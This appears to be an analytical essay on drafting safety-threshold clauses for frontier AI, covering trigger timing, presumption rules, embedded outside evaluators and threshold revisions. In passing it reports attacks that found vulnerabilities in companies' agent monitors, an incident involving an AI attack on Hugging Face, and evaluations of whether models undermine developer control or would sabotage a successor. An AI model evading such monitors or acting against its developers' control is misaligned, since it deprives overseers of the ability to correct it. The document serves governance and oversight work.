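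A clause that requires both expert skill and permission to act alone would miss all three dangerous cases, even if that combination is the most dangerous. System A has no permission to act, system B is not an expert, and people approve system C's work.

The combined clause has an unfair advantage, because these six cases shaped its wording. It would still miss 10,000 copies of system B at 10,000 small firms, all with the same flaw, since no single copy could kill many people. It would also give a false alarm for a hacking model that only vetted defenders can use.

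In its test for system C, the developer would slip known faults into the fleet's work and count how many the reviewers found. Outsiders have already done something similar with the automated systems that monitor agents inside AI companies. METR's *Updates* records that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, and that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities in both.

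### How early should the trigger be?

A clause has to take effect early enough for the developer to build the safeguards. Suppose, purely for illustration, that danger begins when a model has a time horizon of 160 hours, that horizons double every four months, and that the safeguards take 12 months to build. The calculation is:

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If time horizons double every four months and safeguards take twelve months to prepare, horizons will double three times during the preparation. For the safeguards to be ready at 160 hours, the trigger has to be set at 160 ÷ 2^3 = 20 hours. If the drafter set it at 160 hours, horizons would reach 1,280 hours by the time the safeguards were ready.

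The answer is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Trigger level |
|---|---|
| None | 20 hours |
| Horizons double every three months | 10 hours |
| An outside review adds two months before work starts | About 14 hours |
| The safeguards take six months | About 57 hours |

The four-month doubling time is close to METR's estimate of 131 days. The other two figures are invented, and nobody has established that any particular time horizon is dangerous.

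Time horizons also jump from one model to the next. A model with a 19-hour horizon would not trigger the clause. If its successor reached 38 hours four months later, the developer would have only about eight months left to do 12 months' work. Setting the trigger one doubling lower, at 10 hours, would solve this.

Anthropic's original testing method included a margin of this kind, a 6× buffer, but version 2.0 of its policy replaced it with informal estimates of how much further development would improve a model. Anthropic said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine the buffer's exact size. That is true, but a drafter who omits the buffer for lack of a precise figure in effect sets it to zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

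The safeguards don't all need the same trigger. An administrator can withdraw an agent's permissions in a day, so that step could wait until the horizon was near 160 hours. If a filter for dangerous requests takes three months to build, work on it should start at about 95 hours. Only safeguards that take a full year, such as a major security programme, need the 20-hour trigger. Splitting the clause this way makes an early trigger much less burdensome, because the developer has to start only the slowest work at that point.

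Google has alert thresholds just below its critical levels, and in April it added tracked levels for less severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, welcomes the tracked levels because they require a response before the risk becomes severe. But it points out that for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the tracked and critical levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google does not explain. If staff can't tell the two levels apart, the lower one won't give them much warning.

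### What if nobody can tell?

A 20-hour trigger would have been hard to judge in May 2026, when METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A clause therefore needs a rule for when measurements are uncertain. The safest rule is to presume that a system has reached the trigger level unless the developer can rule it out, as Anthropic did voluntarily with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra.

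This presumption also improves the developer's incentives. GovAI explains that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February partly because the old one discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, which would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Under a presumption, a developer gains nothing by running weak tests or delaying the decision, because it can avoid the safeguards only with tests good enough to show that the model falls short.

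The clause should specify what evidence is enough. Google's tracked level for stealth already uses the wording "cannot be ruled out", but according to the analysis of its framework, it is unclear which evaluations would decide the matter. The first consequence should also require little effort and be reversible, such as closer monitoring, because a presumption will cause false alarms.

A fixed date is a useful fallback, but in a safety clause it should bring a duty into effect rather than end one. Under Amazon's commercial contract with OpenAI, the duty to invest would have lapsed at the end of 2028 if neither milestone had happened. In a safety clause, safeguards could instead apply from 1 July unless an outside judge has found by then that the model is below the threshold.

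Triggers based on dates have drawbacks too. Anthropic's first policy called for a full assessment every three months, but the company found that such frequent testing left its teams less time to improve the tests. Version 2.0 changed the interval to six months of accumulated improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective compute. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.8-fold in six months, so a twice-yearly schedule also needs a capability-based trigger.

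Usage thresholds can also catch models whose test scores are unremarkable. Anthropic's current policy requires risk reports to cover any internal model that the company is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", whatever its scores, and the only consequence is a report. In March 2025 METR advised the US government to match triggers to consequences in a similar way. It suggested preparing to require reports and outside oversight above a threshold of scale, and stronger security above a threshold of capability. The government would separately measure how much leading developers relied on AI. This is a good approach because a crude trigger does little damage when it leads only to a report.

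### The developer or a panel?

Developers usually judge their own systems. They have the evidence and can act quickly. OpenAI needed only a few days of testing to conclude that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. But developers also pay for the safeguards, and it may be unclear who inside the company is responsible. The analysis of Google's framework criticizes it for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, and for providing for outside involvement only "as needed".

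Anthropic's policy has more checks. The company shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches anonymously. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can demand an outside review. One is also required if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. The reviewers see nearly everything, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable.

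However, a model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The compulsory review therefore applies only after the company has made the judgement that an outsider most needs to check. In its November declaration, Anthropic said the threshold had been met without finding that any particular model had met it, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the company has a "highly capable" model. The answer also affects the policy's promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. A drafter should avoid using a definition based on a company's rate of progress to decide which models a rule covers.

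In practice, METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports without waiting for that condition. But a voluntary review is easier to cancel.

An agreed panel, like the one OpenAI and Microsoft planned for artificial general intelligence, suits a commercial contract because each side has money at stake and can reject experts who favour the other. A safety policy has no second party to represent the people who might be harmed, so the developer should not choose the panel's members alone. The panel should also be able to open a case without waiting for a declaration from the developer.

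### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but it can't veto publication, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

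OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Some terms differ between assessors.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
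| Goodfire | The models' internal workings during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no payment; no publication of results about internal-only models |

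These terms are narrower than what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says OpenAI appears to be retreating from the promise.

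The restriction on what Transluce can say publicly about internal-only models is the most serious one for a milestone clause. If Transluce found that an unreleased prototype, like the main one behind the attack on Hugging Face, had crossed a threshold, it couldn't tell the public. It could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted report.

Apollo has a different difficulty because it can't publish what OpenAI's employees say unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. This is better than silence, but readers would learn only that some evidence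 was missing.

How much redaction matters depends on the threshold. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. Anthropic's redactions from the November assessment of its research were much more extensive, and some were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid, according to METR. The public will probably never see all the evidence for an automated research threshold, so that threshold needs a judge with full access.

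Companies can also restrict discussion of the thresholds. During testing of the open-weight model gpt-oss, METR (2025) recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for its Preparedness thresholds. METR wanted to compare the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded, but OpenAI asked it to remove the comparison because the draft was confidential. METR did so, and says its conclusions did not change.

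### Can an evaluator be the judge?

The large advantage of working inside the company is access to models during development and to the company's controls. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures and controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent. An outsider can't check a usage threshold without seeing those controls.

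In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to the industry, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges suggests that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

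METR's record is better than this suggests. It told the public that Anthropic might already have crossed its research threshold in July, which was not what the company had said. It also reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can hire more people. But METR does lack the authority of a bank supervisor, who works for a regulator with legal powers, because it is at Anthropic by invitation. Neither company's announced terms let an evaluator decide that a model has crossed a threshold.

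In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection to talk of "auditing". An auditor needs a standard to check against, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, because people can't develop safety standards from judgements they can't examine. This argument applies more to some thresholds than to others. Outside experts can agree on whether a model broke into a browser without help, but they may disagree for years about whether it would sabotage its successor.

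A regulator can compel a company to produce evidence and punish it for refusing. It may lack the expertise to interpret that evidence, but it can get help, as the European AI Office already does from METR. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says deep access for auditors is becoming a legal obligation, and mentions Illinois' new law, SB 315. Anthropic says the best way to apply its recommendations across the industry is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough.

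A safety clause would probably work best if it divided the judgment between the developer and a regulator. The developer could declare a threshold met at any time but could not decide alone that a model was below it. The developer's own evaluators would gather the evidence and publish a recommendation, and the regulator would decide by a fixed deadline. If the regulator missed the deadline, the safeguards would apply until it decided. This would take longer than letting the developer judge itself, and the timing calculation would have to include the extra months.

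### Do developers move the goalposts?

A good judge helps little if the developer can change the threshold. Critics say that developers rewrite their thresholds as their models approach them, and Anthropic's repeated changes to its research threshold fit that description. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic in February, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low.

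Anthropic replies, at least about the wording, that the early versions were wrong. It says in its changelog that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The evidence partly supports this defence. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after revising it in July, which would be odd if the revision had been meant to avoid it. Google's April update was also stricter, adding lower levels and tightening the security it recommends against misuse.

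The defence works much better for changes to definitions than for changes to consequences. Faulty wording is a reason to correct the wording, but it doesn't explain why a developer should do less once a model reaches the level. Anthropic had a separate argument for changing the pause commitment, which was that the world might be less safe if it stopped while less careful companies continued. GovAI largely accepts this and thinks an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. It also notes that the promise was never absolute. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. People who had relied on the commitment without reading the footnotes still had some reason to feel misled.

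Anthropic's board can currently approve a change and publish it on the day it takes effect. A better clause would make it harder to weaken a threshold at the last minute while still allowing corrections. Before a change took effect, an outside reviewer would apply the old and new wording to the developer's current models and those in training. If the results were the same, the change could go ahead at once. If a model met the old threshold but not the new one, the old safeguards would stay in place for that model until the reviewer approved the change.
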